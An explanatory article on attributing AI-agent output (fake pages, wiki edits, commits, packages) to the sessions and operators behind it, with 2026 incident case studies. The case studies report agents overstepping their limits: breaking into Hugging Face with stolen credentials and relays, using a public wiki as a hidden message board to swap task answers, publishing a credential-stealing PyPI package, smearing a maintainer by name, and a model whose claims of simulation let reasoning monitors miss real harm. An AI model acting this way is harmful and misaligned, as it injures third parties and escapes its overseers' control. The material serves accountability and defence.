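# Tracing code, websites and transactions back to the AI agent session that made them

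## What it takes to trace an artifact to a session

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, through actions such as running commands, writing files, filling in web forms and spending money. A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, including its prompts, the model's outputs and the tool calls. An artifact is anything the session leaves in the world, such as a piece of code, a website, a wiki edit, a rented cloud server or a payment. Tracing means starting from an artifact and looking for the session that made it, then for the account behind the session, and sometimes for a person.

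Two parties matter at every step. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. The provider is the company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that hosts the model and records each call to it against an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "agent attribution" for the problem of finding the operator responsible for something an agent did. The operator may mean no harm. In one of the paper's examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods another company's service with requests, and that company can see the traffic but doesn't know whom to contact.

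### From a web page to a person

Suppose a bank's fraud team finds a web page that copies the bank's login screen and collects customers' passwords. At an operator's request, an AI agent wrote the page's code, opened an account with a hosting company and uploaded the files. The fraud team has the page and can work out which company hosts it. The host also has the time of the upload, the network address it came from, and the customer's account and means of payment, but neither the page nor the host's records identify the agent session that made it.

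The evidence for that is in the session log, which the provider keeps and the operator may also have. The provider's log very likely contains the page's code word for word, since the model wrote it, but the provider has no reason to look. As Chocron and colleagues point out, a provider sees the calls to its model but not the agent's actions outside the provider's systems, which are all the victim sees. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the victim had the attack traffic and OpenAI had the logs. If the operator runs an open model on their own hardware, no provider has a log.

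An artifact can also trace back to more than one session. For example, one session may write a page and another may repair it the next day. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) compared the content of 45 real coding-agent sessions and found 24 pairs in which one session reused the work of another. A rule that paired sessions less than ten minutes apart recovered only 6 of the 24, because 95.5% of the reuse came after a longer gap. So the upload time on the host's server is a weak clue, since it may point to the last session that touched the page or to none of them.

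Tracing a session to an account is easier, because the provider already stores the two together. But the account may not belong to whoever ran the session. Many people use a model through another company's product, in which case the provider's records name that company, and identifying the user requires that company's records. Organisations also share accounts internally. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys (the passwords programs use to call a service), so one account may represent a whole department.

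The last step, linking the account to a person, depends on the details the customer gave at signup. A fraudster can give a false name or use a stolen login. Even if the details are accurate, a bank will normally need the police or a court to obtain them. Delegation between agents makes it harder to identify the person responsible. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which human authorised the final action when one agent hands part of a job to a second, which hands part of it to a third.

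Tracing an artifact this way is slow but possible. Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods are good enough for a single incident, which investigators can trace by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process. But they argue that each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents can produce incidents much faster than investigators can trace them.

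### Four ways to make the first step

The step from page to session is the one with no routine answer, and there are four ways to attempt it.

The simplest way to make an artifact traceable is to write a session identifier into it. This is a string or web address that refers to only one session. An agent building a website might leave the identifier in a comment in the page's code, where a fraud team could read it and take it to the agent's provider.

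Before the name "agent attribution" was in use, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, meaning roughly one user's chat session. The unit is this small because existing identifiers are too coarse. A user account distinguishes between customers but not between a customer's sessions, and an API token identifies a user or device to only one service. The proposed ID would hold an identifier for the instance and other information that might be useful, such as the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, or the IDs of other instances it started.

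Chan and colleagues work through a case of scam phone calls. A user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different AI companies, and each places calls through a telephone service, which stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues claim only a modest gain, since the police could also have traced network addresses through internet providers, with more time and effort. The scheme fails if the scammer picks companies that issue no IDs or runs the sub-agents at home, unless the telephone service rejects callers without an ID. They recommend limited experimentation, mainly where agents move money or contact people.

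A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), discusses these IDs alongside identity binding, which means checking who somebody is and then tying that identity to an agent or its actions. It compares identity binding to number plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it on a proper request, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

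Instead of a bare identifier, the provider or the agent's software can issue a signed record about the artifact. That takes three ingredients:

- Metadata is information about a file that travels with it, such as the date and camera model stored in a photograph. Ordinary metadata is easy to edit.
- A hash is a short string that a fixed calculation produces from a file's bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, one changed letter gives a completely different one, and with a good method nobody can in practice construct a second file to match.
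- A digital signature is the result of a calculation on a message with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message.

For the fake login page, the provider would compute the page's hash and write a provenance record (data on how, when and by what an artifact was made) stating that the file with this hash came from a certain session on a certain day. The provider would then sign the record, and the signed version is called an attestation. If somebody alters the page, its hash no longer matches the record, and if somebody alters the record, the signature is no longer valid. The signature does not establish that the record was true to begin with. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of labels for images, audio and video, likewise argues that how much trust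 content deserves depends on how much one trusts the signer.

An investigator can also check the content for a watermark or match it by its fingerprint. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generating system adds to its output and that a detector with the right key can find. In an image, it can carry a tracking number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. A fingerprint doesn't require marking the file in advance. It is a hash computed from a reduced version of the content, so that small edits leave it unchanged, and the investigator compares it with a database. Watermarks work poorly in text. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing can defeat them and that detection gets worse on short passages, and a fake login page may have only forty words.

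Searching session logs can work even if the artifact carries no identifier. For example, a fraud team can send a web page's text to an AI provider and ask which session produced it. The team has to guess the right provider, and the provider has to agree to search. It helps if the investigator has planted a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent later reads.

Some of these links are more reliable than others, even when they point to the same session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates links that the software around the agent recorded as it ran, links that a person or model inferred afterwards, and links that the agent itself declared. It ranks declared links lowest. By that standard, a session address that the agent typed into its own page is weaker evidence than the same address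 that the software running the agent added automatically, though the two look identical to the fraud team. A match from a log search is an inference, and its reliability depends on how distinctive the text was.

### Exact binding against survival

The signed record contains a hash of the page's exact bytes, so nobody can attach it to a different page and frame an innocent session. But the hash no longer matches if the operator changes one colour or the host compresses an image inside the file. The comment in the page's code survives a colour change, but someone can also copy it into a page that the session never touched.

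The terms "hard binding" and "soft binding" come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a technical standard for signed records about media files. Its specification defines a hard binding as one or more cryptographic hashes that uniquely identify a file or part of it. A soft binding is either a fingerprint, which need not be unique, or an invisible watermark.

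In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues list three attacks on an identifier and show why a link can't easily both resist forgery and survive editing. An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the recipient, which encryption in transit prevents. An attacker can invent an ID and claim that a reputable company issued it, which a signature prevents. An attacker can also present a genuine ID with another system's work. A signature on the ID alone doesn't prevent this, because the ID is real. The defence is to tie the ID to the particular output, but if a hash ties them, the link breaks at the first edit to the output.

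Stripping, the loss or removal of a link, is often unintentional. For example, tools that shrink web pages to make them load faster routinely delete comments. The usual remedy is to combine the two kinds of binding. Under the C2PA standard, if a file loses its signed record, a watermark or fingerprint can still lead to a stored copy of the record. Young and colleagues consider a signed record plus a watermark that points to it the most promising combination for media. They reject fingerprints as a basis for high-confidence results because different files can have matching fingerprints. A recovered record describes the original file, so its hash will not match a copy with altered bytes, and someone still has to judge whether the copy is close enough. Young and colleagues expect all three techniques to fail against very capable attackers, such as states.

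### Five tests for a link

Whether a given link is any use depends on five things.

- *Coverage.* How many artifacts of the relevant kind have the link at all? If one company's agent signs its pages and the fraudster used another's, the signatures are no help.
- *Forgeability.* How hard is it to produce a link to a session that did not make the artifact? The cost of such false attribution falls on whoever owns that session. Chan and colleagues warned of accusations against innocent users without the expertise to show where the system went wrong, and advised against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.
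- *Survival after export.* Export means moving an artifact out of the system where it was made, by copying, building or rehosting it. Does the link come along?
- *Privacy cost.* What does the link reveal about people who have done nothing wrong? A database that connects session identifiers to accounts is something for thieves to steal and for governments to demand. Chan and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, add that a loss of anonymity can put people off whistleblowing.
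- *Who can follow the link.* A public web address works for anybody. A random number works only for the provider that issued it, and for those whom the provider chooses, or a court orders it, to tell.

A design that does well on one of these often does worse on another. The public address is the most convenient for the fraud team, but it also exposes the session to everyone else. Otsuka and colleagues describe this conflict in audit logs, where an investigator needs to connect events across agents and over time, but privacy requires that nobody can. They know of no framework that meets both needs.

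### Attribution and takedown

The bank most urgently wants the page taken down, and it may not need to identify the session for that. The host can compare the page with the bank's real one and remove the fake without knowing whether a human or an agent built it. This works just as well when the model ran on the operator's own machine and there is no provider to ask.

Taking down a page does nothing about the agent, which can put the same page up with another host within minutes. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat stopping a harmful action and identifying the deployment behind it as separate achievements. Once the provider has found the session, it can warn the operator, slow the account down or suspend it, and preserve the evidence, all without knowing who the operator is. If the operator is careless rather than malicious, the warning may be enough. The final step, linking the account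 to a person, becomes necessary when somebody wants compensation or a prosecution, and it intrudes most on privacy.

### How surveys in 2026 describe the gap

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important for security and monitoring, and rates infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature. Otsuka and colleagues locate the weakness between organisations. When an agent at one company passes work to an agent at a second, which passes it to an agent at a third, no standard ensures that the three companies' logs agree or even have compatible formats. They cite a survey in which only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into communication between agents.

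In the descriptions of agent-recording systems they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or other protection that would expose later changes to a log, so whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder it. This matters little to a developer debugging their own agent, but a good deal to a bank that must rely on a log someone else holds. There is no obvious easy fix, because removing private material from a log before disclosure can also remove what an outsider would need to check. Chocron and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the provider is honest.

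## Incidents of 2026 that were traced without identifiers

In several incidents in 2026, investigators had no session identifier, signature or watermark to help them work out whose AI agents had broken into a company's systems or filled a website with messages. They traced some incidents to particular sessions and others only to a company. In one case, the operator came forward but stayed anonymous.

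### Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half the evidence

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how good its models were at hacking, and they were looking for material that would help them pass the test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates on which the two companies found this out:

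- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed in a blog post that it had had a security incident.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff linked the activity to a run of the hacking test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
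- On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. After the two companies compared findings, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed this publicly.

The alert on 19 July was partly luck, because the agents set it off by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which according to OpenAI played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious internal activity to the same hacking test and advised that the run could continue. Tracing internal activity to a test was easier than connecting the test to an outside victim, which took a second company's help.

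Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the intruder did. It recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI had the test runs, the messages the agents had left for each other, and files the agents had kept in an outside account on a file-storage platform that OpenAI's report calls Organization 1.

Three matches linked the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its staff had seen that an attacker had taken them. It had also found the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

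None of these would be conclusive alone. Two unconnected intruders can hold the same stolen credential, and OpenAI's report says only that this match made a common incident possible. Anyone can type a hostname into a request, although someone trying to frame OpenAI would first have had to learn an internal server's name. The shared account is stronger evidence because both companies found it in separate investigations. OpenAI could also compare all three with its own records of the test runs, which an outside impostor could not easily have planted.

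### Borrowed machines and borrowed accounts

Hugging Face could not trace the traffic by network address alone, because one agent had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal's cloud computing platform and used it as a relay. Requests sent through the relay would appear to come from that customer, so an investigator who relied on the address would have blamed someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

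The accounts were just as misleading, because the agents used logins that belonged to real Hugging Face users and that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The Organization 1 account also belonged to an ordinary user, and the agents used it for storage from 9 to 13 July. Tracing any of these accounts would have correctly identified its registered owner but wrongly attributed the agents' activity to that person.

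The shared-key problem that Otsuka and colleagues described also occurred inside OpenAI. Many of its research workloads used one shared login for the server that supplied software packages, so the login alone could not distinguish one run from another. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier break-in by its agents.

The attack also did not come from a single session. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in an outside review of the incident, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with each other, 700 of which went on to take part in the attack. The agents shared credentials and files, so one might find a login, another try it and a third use it to copy data. Even if every request had included a session identifier, Hugging Face would have had hundreds of different identifiers.

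Once OpenAI knew where to look, it could tell many of these actions apart. Its report attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and also describes actions by individual agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential it had found on the agents' message board. Only OpenAI could do this sorting, and outsiders have had limited means of checking it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside review and gave the reviewers only a few days at its offices.

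### Anthropic searched its sessions for victims

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. This time, investigators started with the sessions and looked for victims. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

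Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 it examined, and four of the six had attacked the same organisation. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

A victim who hasn't noticed an intrusion won't start an investigation, however good the identifiers are. One of the organisations had lost login credentials, and the intruder had got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Australia's government was also unaware of an intrusion, and for longer. CPO Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got into a national health portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.

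A provider's search can also miss incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had overlooked. It had used AI agents for that search to save time. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic could find it only because it still had transcripts about seven months old, and providers differ in how long they keep such records.

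Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did not miss another incident that severe, but the company was searching its own records with its own model. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

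Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed one of the incidents. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors detected no real harm. This shows why an agent's own declarations are weak evidence in a search of this kind. A record of the addresses a session connected to doesn't depend on what the model wrote about them.

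### A malicious package that PyPI removed by itself

During one of the tests, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. This was the incident that the monitors would have missed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's automated security systems removed it.

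Removing the package did not require knowing who was responsible, as with the bank's fake login page. Looking for the publisher first would have wasted time, because the account led only to a disposable email address. Anthropic told PyPI about the package's origin afterwards, once its review had found the run.

But the package was removed from PyPI too late for one security company, whose scanner had already installed it to check it for malware. The package had sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. Finding the session helped the company because the transcript showed which credentials the model had taken and what it did with them.

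### Clues in the wiki edits

In the third case, the evidence was public from the start, and outsiders did the tracing. DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, AI agents began using it as a message board to swap answers to timed research tasks. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, discovered the messages in late August and published their findings on 4 September. A moderator had deleted many of the pages by then, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

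According to Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI for reasons given in the Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Some of the clues are much stronger than others.

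About half of the users had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names are the most noticeable clue and the easiest to fake, since anyone could have typed them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counted 3,700 different names and sensibly called the agents "self-identifying", since one person with a script could have generated that many names in seconds.

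In the busiest week, the edits averaged more than one a minute, day and night, which shows that software was making them. The speed is not enough to identify whose software it was, because any programmer could write software that edits as fast.

The content of the messages is somewhat better evidence. The agents concentrated on narrow technical questions of the type that AI companies use to train and test their models. Faking this would take more work, because an impostor would have to invent thousands of plausible tasks and discuss them convincingly, though the impostor's own agents could do most of it. The larger problem is that every leading AI company gives its models such tasks. OpenAI's models are also not the only ones that leave notes. Steptoe describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which separate agents, most of them running Anthropic's Mythos 5, used a public code repository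 as a message board.

Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The network address of a working connection to a website is hard to fake, but machines on Azure are easy to rent, and many companies rent them. The agents also used addresses from other cloud companies and from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

The logs also recorded visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network addresses, which are the best clue because an impostor could not easily have arranged them. In the timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these visits took place on 21 and 22 June, and the edits died out on 22 June. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

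Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Those visits would show only that OpenAI was interested, since a company might well look at a site where somebody else's agents were using its name. Visits just before the edits stopped, however, suggest that the visitors could stop them. The obvious alternative is that the moderator stopped the edits, but the moderator had been deleting pages for weeks, and the agents had responded by making backup copies. The burst of edits in July fits the shutdown theory less well, although it was on a different topic and may have come from a different set of runs.

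An impostor would also have needed a reason to spend weeks writing to an almost abandoned wiki where nobody was likely to look. Together, the clues made OpenAI the likely source before the company said anything, but they were far from enough to identify a session. Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A forger on the wiki could not have produced that evidence, but readers have to trust the reporters' account.

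### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI first said that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. On 5 September, the day after the report was published, it posted a statement describing the "wiki incident" as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement in full. The statement confirms that OpenAI ran the agents, but it doesn't list the sites, the sessions or the number of edits. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not give the date.

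Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published wiki data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases on other sites. By 10 September, a volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, and the group could not connect most of the sites to any company.

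Searching for repeated names and phrases is less reliable now that the researchers have published their data, because anyone can copy the names and phrases. A match in an edit made after 4 September is therefore much weaker evidence than a match in one made in May. The date on an edit helps if it comes from the website's server and not from the agent.

Some traces could also lead to the wrong person. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded the agents' queries for FBI crime data and the access key they used. The key belonged to someone else, who had not protected it. It could help researchers connect agent activity on different sites, but it would identify only the person the agents had taken it from.

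The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that traffic from agents it believes OpenAI operated "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Other accounts are less cautious, and the opening of Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) refers simply to "OpenAI agents".

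The foundation had also focused its search on agents operated by OpenAI. That was reasonable after the summer's events, but such a search is more likely to find OpenAI's agents than anyone else's, and it may count another company's agents as OpenAI's. The foundation published a list of the edits, so outsiders can check what the agents wrote, but only OpenAI can check the edits against its session logs. A canary would give a site like Wikipedia something specific to ask the provider to look for.

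### The blog post about Scott Shambaugh

In all of these cases, the agents belonged to a large company that kept logs and eventually searched them. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, had no such company to turn to in February 2026. He had rejected a code change submitted by an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

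Shambaugh described what followed on his blog. He knew the agent's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and could read the agent's website and all its posts, but none of this identified a person. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that anyone can install on their own computer and connect to a model of their choice. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is in theory responsible for it, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on.

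The agent was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack about eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it had been acting without a human at the keyboard. Like the speed of the wiki edits, the timing is evidence of how the agent was running but not of who was running it. A person could have typed a single instruction during those hours without disturbing the pattern.

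Someone who said they were the agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. Public identification went no further. The agent had run on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Even a provider willing to search its logs might have found only fragments of the work, and would still have had to connect its customer's account to a person.

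Knowing who runs an agent doesn't always show how much that person directed it. After Wikipedia's volunteers banned another AI agent that had been editing articles, the agent published complaints about its treatment. Its operator, Jacobs, spoke openly to reporters, although he objected to the volunteers' efforts to find out who was running it. According to Gizmodo, he admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The public posts don't show how much of the idea was his, but the session log could, if he kept it, because it would include whatever he typed.

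## Session links in commit messages

People can use a session log to answer questions that an agent's public output leaves open, but only if they can find the log. Some agents now include a link to it in the commit message for each code change.

Most software projects keep their history in a program called Git, and a commit is one saved step in that history. It contains a snapshot of the project's files, the ID of the previous commit, an author's name and email address, a date, and a message describing the change. The commit's own ID is a hash of all this, so editing the message changes the ID. It also changes the IDs of all later commits, since each one contains the ID of the one before it.

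A trailer is a line of the form "Name: value" in the last paragraph of a commit message. PeskyPotato (2026) points out in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits* that trailers are much older than their use for AI, and that software can read them easily. Git does not check whether the value is true.

### Where the three trailers lead

Programmers have long used the Co-Authored-By trailer to credit a colleague, and the makers of coding agents adopted it to credit the agent. According to *attribution output*, a guide to the settings of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the default text is "Generated with Claude Code" followed by a Co-Authored-By line with the model's name and a no-reply address at Anthropic. Everyone who uses the same model gets the same line, so it doesn't identify the session or account that produced the commit.

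Users can usually remove the attribution text. In Claude Code they set it to an empty string, as Velazquez (2026) explains in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*. OpenAI's Codex has a similar setting. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) describes how the program adds whatever text the user enters to the commit, so a Codex user could credit Claude. The guide also suggests putting the session's ID in the name of the branch, which is a label for a line of work in Git. The branch name then identifies the session, but it isn't part of the commit, and many projects delete branches after merging them.

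In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* that its cloud-based Copilot agent would add an Agent-Logs-Url trailer to its commits, linking each one to a log of the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. GitHub also lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who started the task as co-author, the reverse of Claude Code's arrangement. A reader can therefore find that person's GitHub account from the commit without opening the log.

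Anyone with access to a repository (a project's stored files and history) can see its cloud sessions, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. For a public project, that seems to mean everyone. Users can archive these sessions but not delete them, and the guide doesn't describe a setting to leave out the link. An organisation that doesn't want the links can keep the cloud agent switched off. Copilot sessions on a user's own computer are private by default and the user can delete them, but GitHub announced the links only for the cloud agent.

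Anthropic's equivalent is a Claude-Session trailer containing a claude.ai address. Claude Code adds it when the session runs in the cloud, or when it runs on the user's computer with Remote Control connected, which lets the user follow and steer a local session from a phone or browser. Claude Code also puts the link in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change that other people review before it enters the project. The `attribution.sessionUrl` setting can turn off the link without removing the Co-Authored-By line.

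Most people who click a Claude-Session link will not be able to open the session. According to Anthropic's *Remote Control*, a session that automatically connects to Remote Control appears only in the user's own account, and nobody else has access to it. The user can share a session by link. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains that users can also permanently delete a cloud session and its data, so a commit may still contain a link to a session that no longer exists.

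If a bank's fraud team found a Claude-Session trailer in the source code of a fake login page, it probably couldn't read the session. But the team would know to ask Anthropic, which could look up that one session instead of searching all of them for matching text.

### A sample commit, line by line

Here is an invented commit from a Claude Code session with Remote Control connected, as Git would display it:

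```
commit 7c1e9a4
Author: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
Date:   Tue Sep 8 14:02:11 2026 +0200

    Fix redirect after password reset

    Generated with Claude Code

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
    Claude-Session: https://claude.ai/code/session_EXAMPLE
```

- *The commit ID* (shortened here) lets anyone check that the files, names, date and message are the same as when somebody first noted the ID. It is no evidence of who made the commit.
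- *The author* is whatever name and address someone entered in Git's settings on that computer. Git doesn't verify either.
- *The date* comes from the computer's clock, and the user can override it.
- *The description* is a summary that the agent probably wrote. A reviewer can compare it with the changed files.
- *"Generated with Claude Code"* and *Co-Authored-By* are statements that a particular tool and model took part. They are default text, and anyone can edit or copy them.
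- *Claude-Session* is the only line that refers to one session. On its own, it shows that whoever wrote the message had an address of the right form, or made one up.

The last line becomes good evidence when somebody compares it with the log. If Dana's agent made the commit, the log should contain the edits, the command that committed them, and Git's reply, which normally includes the shortened commit ID. The commit and the session then point to each other. Dana and Anthropic can make this comparison, but a stranger reading the repository can't.

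### Forged trailers and mistaken ones

Adding a session link to a commit that no agent touched takes one command:

```
git commit --trailer "Claude-Session: https://claude.ai/code/session_EXAMPLE"
```

Public repositories contain links to real sessions, so a forger could copy Dana's link into a commit with malicious code and publish it under Dana's name. Git would accept the commit, and it would look like the genuine one above. Dana could show that the session contains no such change if the log still exists, but if Dana had deleted it for ordinary reasons, the deletion might look like concealment.

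A Copilot commit is much harder to forge, because GitHub signs the cloud agent's commits and displays them as "Verified". A forger can copy the Agent-Logs-Url line but cannot produce the agent's signature. Readers still have to check for the signature, and a program that collects trailers but ignores signatures would accept the forgery.

Trailers can also be wrong when nobody has forged them. Version 1.110 of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, introduced a setting, off by default, that credits Copilot as a commit's co-author. dmitrivMS, in *VS Code changes default for Copilot co-author attribution in commit messages*, describes how version 1.117 changed the default to "all" from 22 April 2026, which was meant to credit Copilot for any AI-generated code. But Arthur, in *VS Code Now Credits Copilot on Every Commit by Default*, reported that the editor was adding Copilot to every commit, including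 those whose code people had written themselves. The trailer names no session, so it could not lead an investigator to the wrong account, but a Copilot credit in a VS Code commit from those weeks is nearly worthless as evidence that Copilot wrote any of the code.

A session link can also point to the wrong session when a second agent amends a commit, which means replacing it with a corrected version. Git keeps the old commit message unless someone changes it, so the second session's code can end up with the first session's link. Claude Code's automatic mode now blocks the agent from amending a commit that it didn't make in the same session. Anthropic presents this as protection against destructive commands, but it also prevents this mislabeling.

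### What happens to the link when the code moves

Projects rarely leave commits exactly as an agent made them. The table follows the sample commit through five common operations.

| Operation | The link | The commit ID |
|---|---|---|
| Rebase | Survives by default | Changes |
| Squash merge | Depends on the new message | Changes |
| Fork | Survives | Stays the same |
| Source download without history | Disappears | Often recoverable from the archive |
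| Compiled build | Disappears | Present only if the build tool recorded it |

A rebase replays commits on top of a newer version of the project. Git copies each message, including its trailers, but creates a new commit with a new ID. Dana's link would still work, but the ID in the session log would no longer match the commit, so somebody would have to compare the code itself. Any signature on the old commit is also lost.

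A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one. On GitHub, the project's settings determine the default text of the combined message, which the person merging can edit. The session links are lost if the message contains only the pull request's title. If it contains all the old messages, the links remain as text, but most are now in the middle of the message, where Git no longer treats them as trailers, so a program that reads only trailers will miss them. The new commit may also link to several sessions without showing which session wrote which lines, a problem that line-by-line records address. GitHub normally signs the new commit itself, but that signature is not evidence that the links somebody left in or typed into the message are correct.

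The original commits usually remain visible on the pull request's page, so an investigator with access to the page can still find the link there. GitHub stores that page outside the Git history, so a project that moves to another host may leave it behind.

A fork copies a repository's full history, including its commit messages. One commit in a repository of Claude Code advice, *Settings Best Practice*, appears on a private server with a claude.ai session address at the end of its message. The address has no "Claude-Session:" in front of it, so a search for that trailer would miss it, but a search for claude.ai addresses would find it.

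A ZIP download of the source code contains the files but not the commit messages. Git can store the commit's ID in the archive, however, and an investigator with that ID and access to the original repository can look up the message. Compiled programs don't include commit messages either, but some build tools, including Go's standard ones, can record the commit ID in the program. For the fake login page, this helps only if the fraud team can find the repository, and uploading a page to a web host normally leaves the commit history on the operator's computer.

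*Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) proposes recording more in the commit itself, with trailers for the tool, the model and each prompt. The record would survive even if the provider deleted the log, but anyone with a copy of the repository could read the prompts. As an alternative, Spinellis suggests Git notes, which are comments that Git stores separately from the commit. Notes keep the commit message short, but Git doesn't copy them to a new clone by default, so they are easier to lose.

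### The dispute over Claude Code's default

Claude Code adds its session link to commit messages by default, without asking. Users objected in issue 66504 on the program's public tracker. *Claude Code schreibt Session-Links in Commits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee replied on 17 August that only web and Remote Control sessions get the link and that users can disable it. The issue was then closed.

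On 28 August a user objected that practically all sessions were now remote, because `/rc`, the sign for Remote Control, appeared in every session they ran. A second user confirmed this. If they were right, Anthropic's reply was accurate but not very reassuring, since the exception now applied to practically all sessions. The discussion reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, that weekend.

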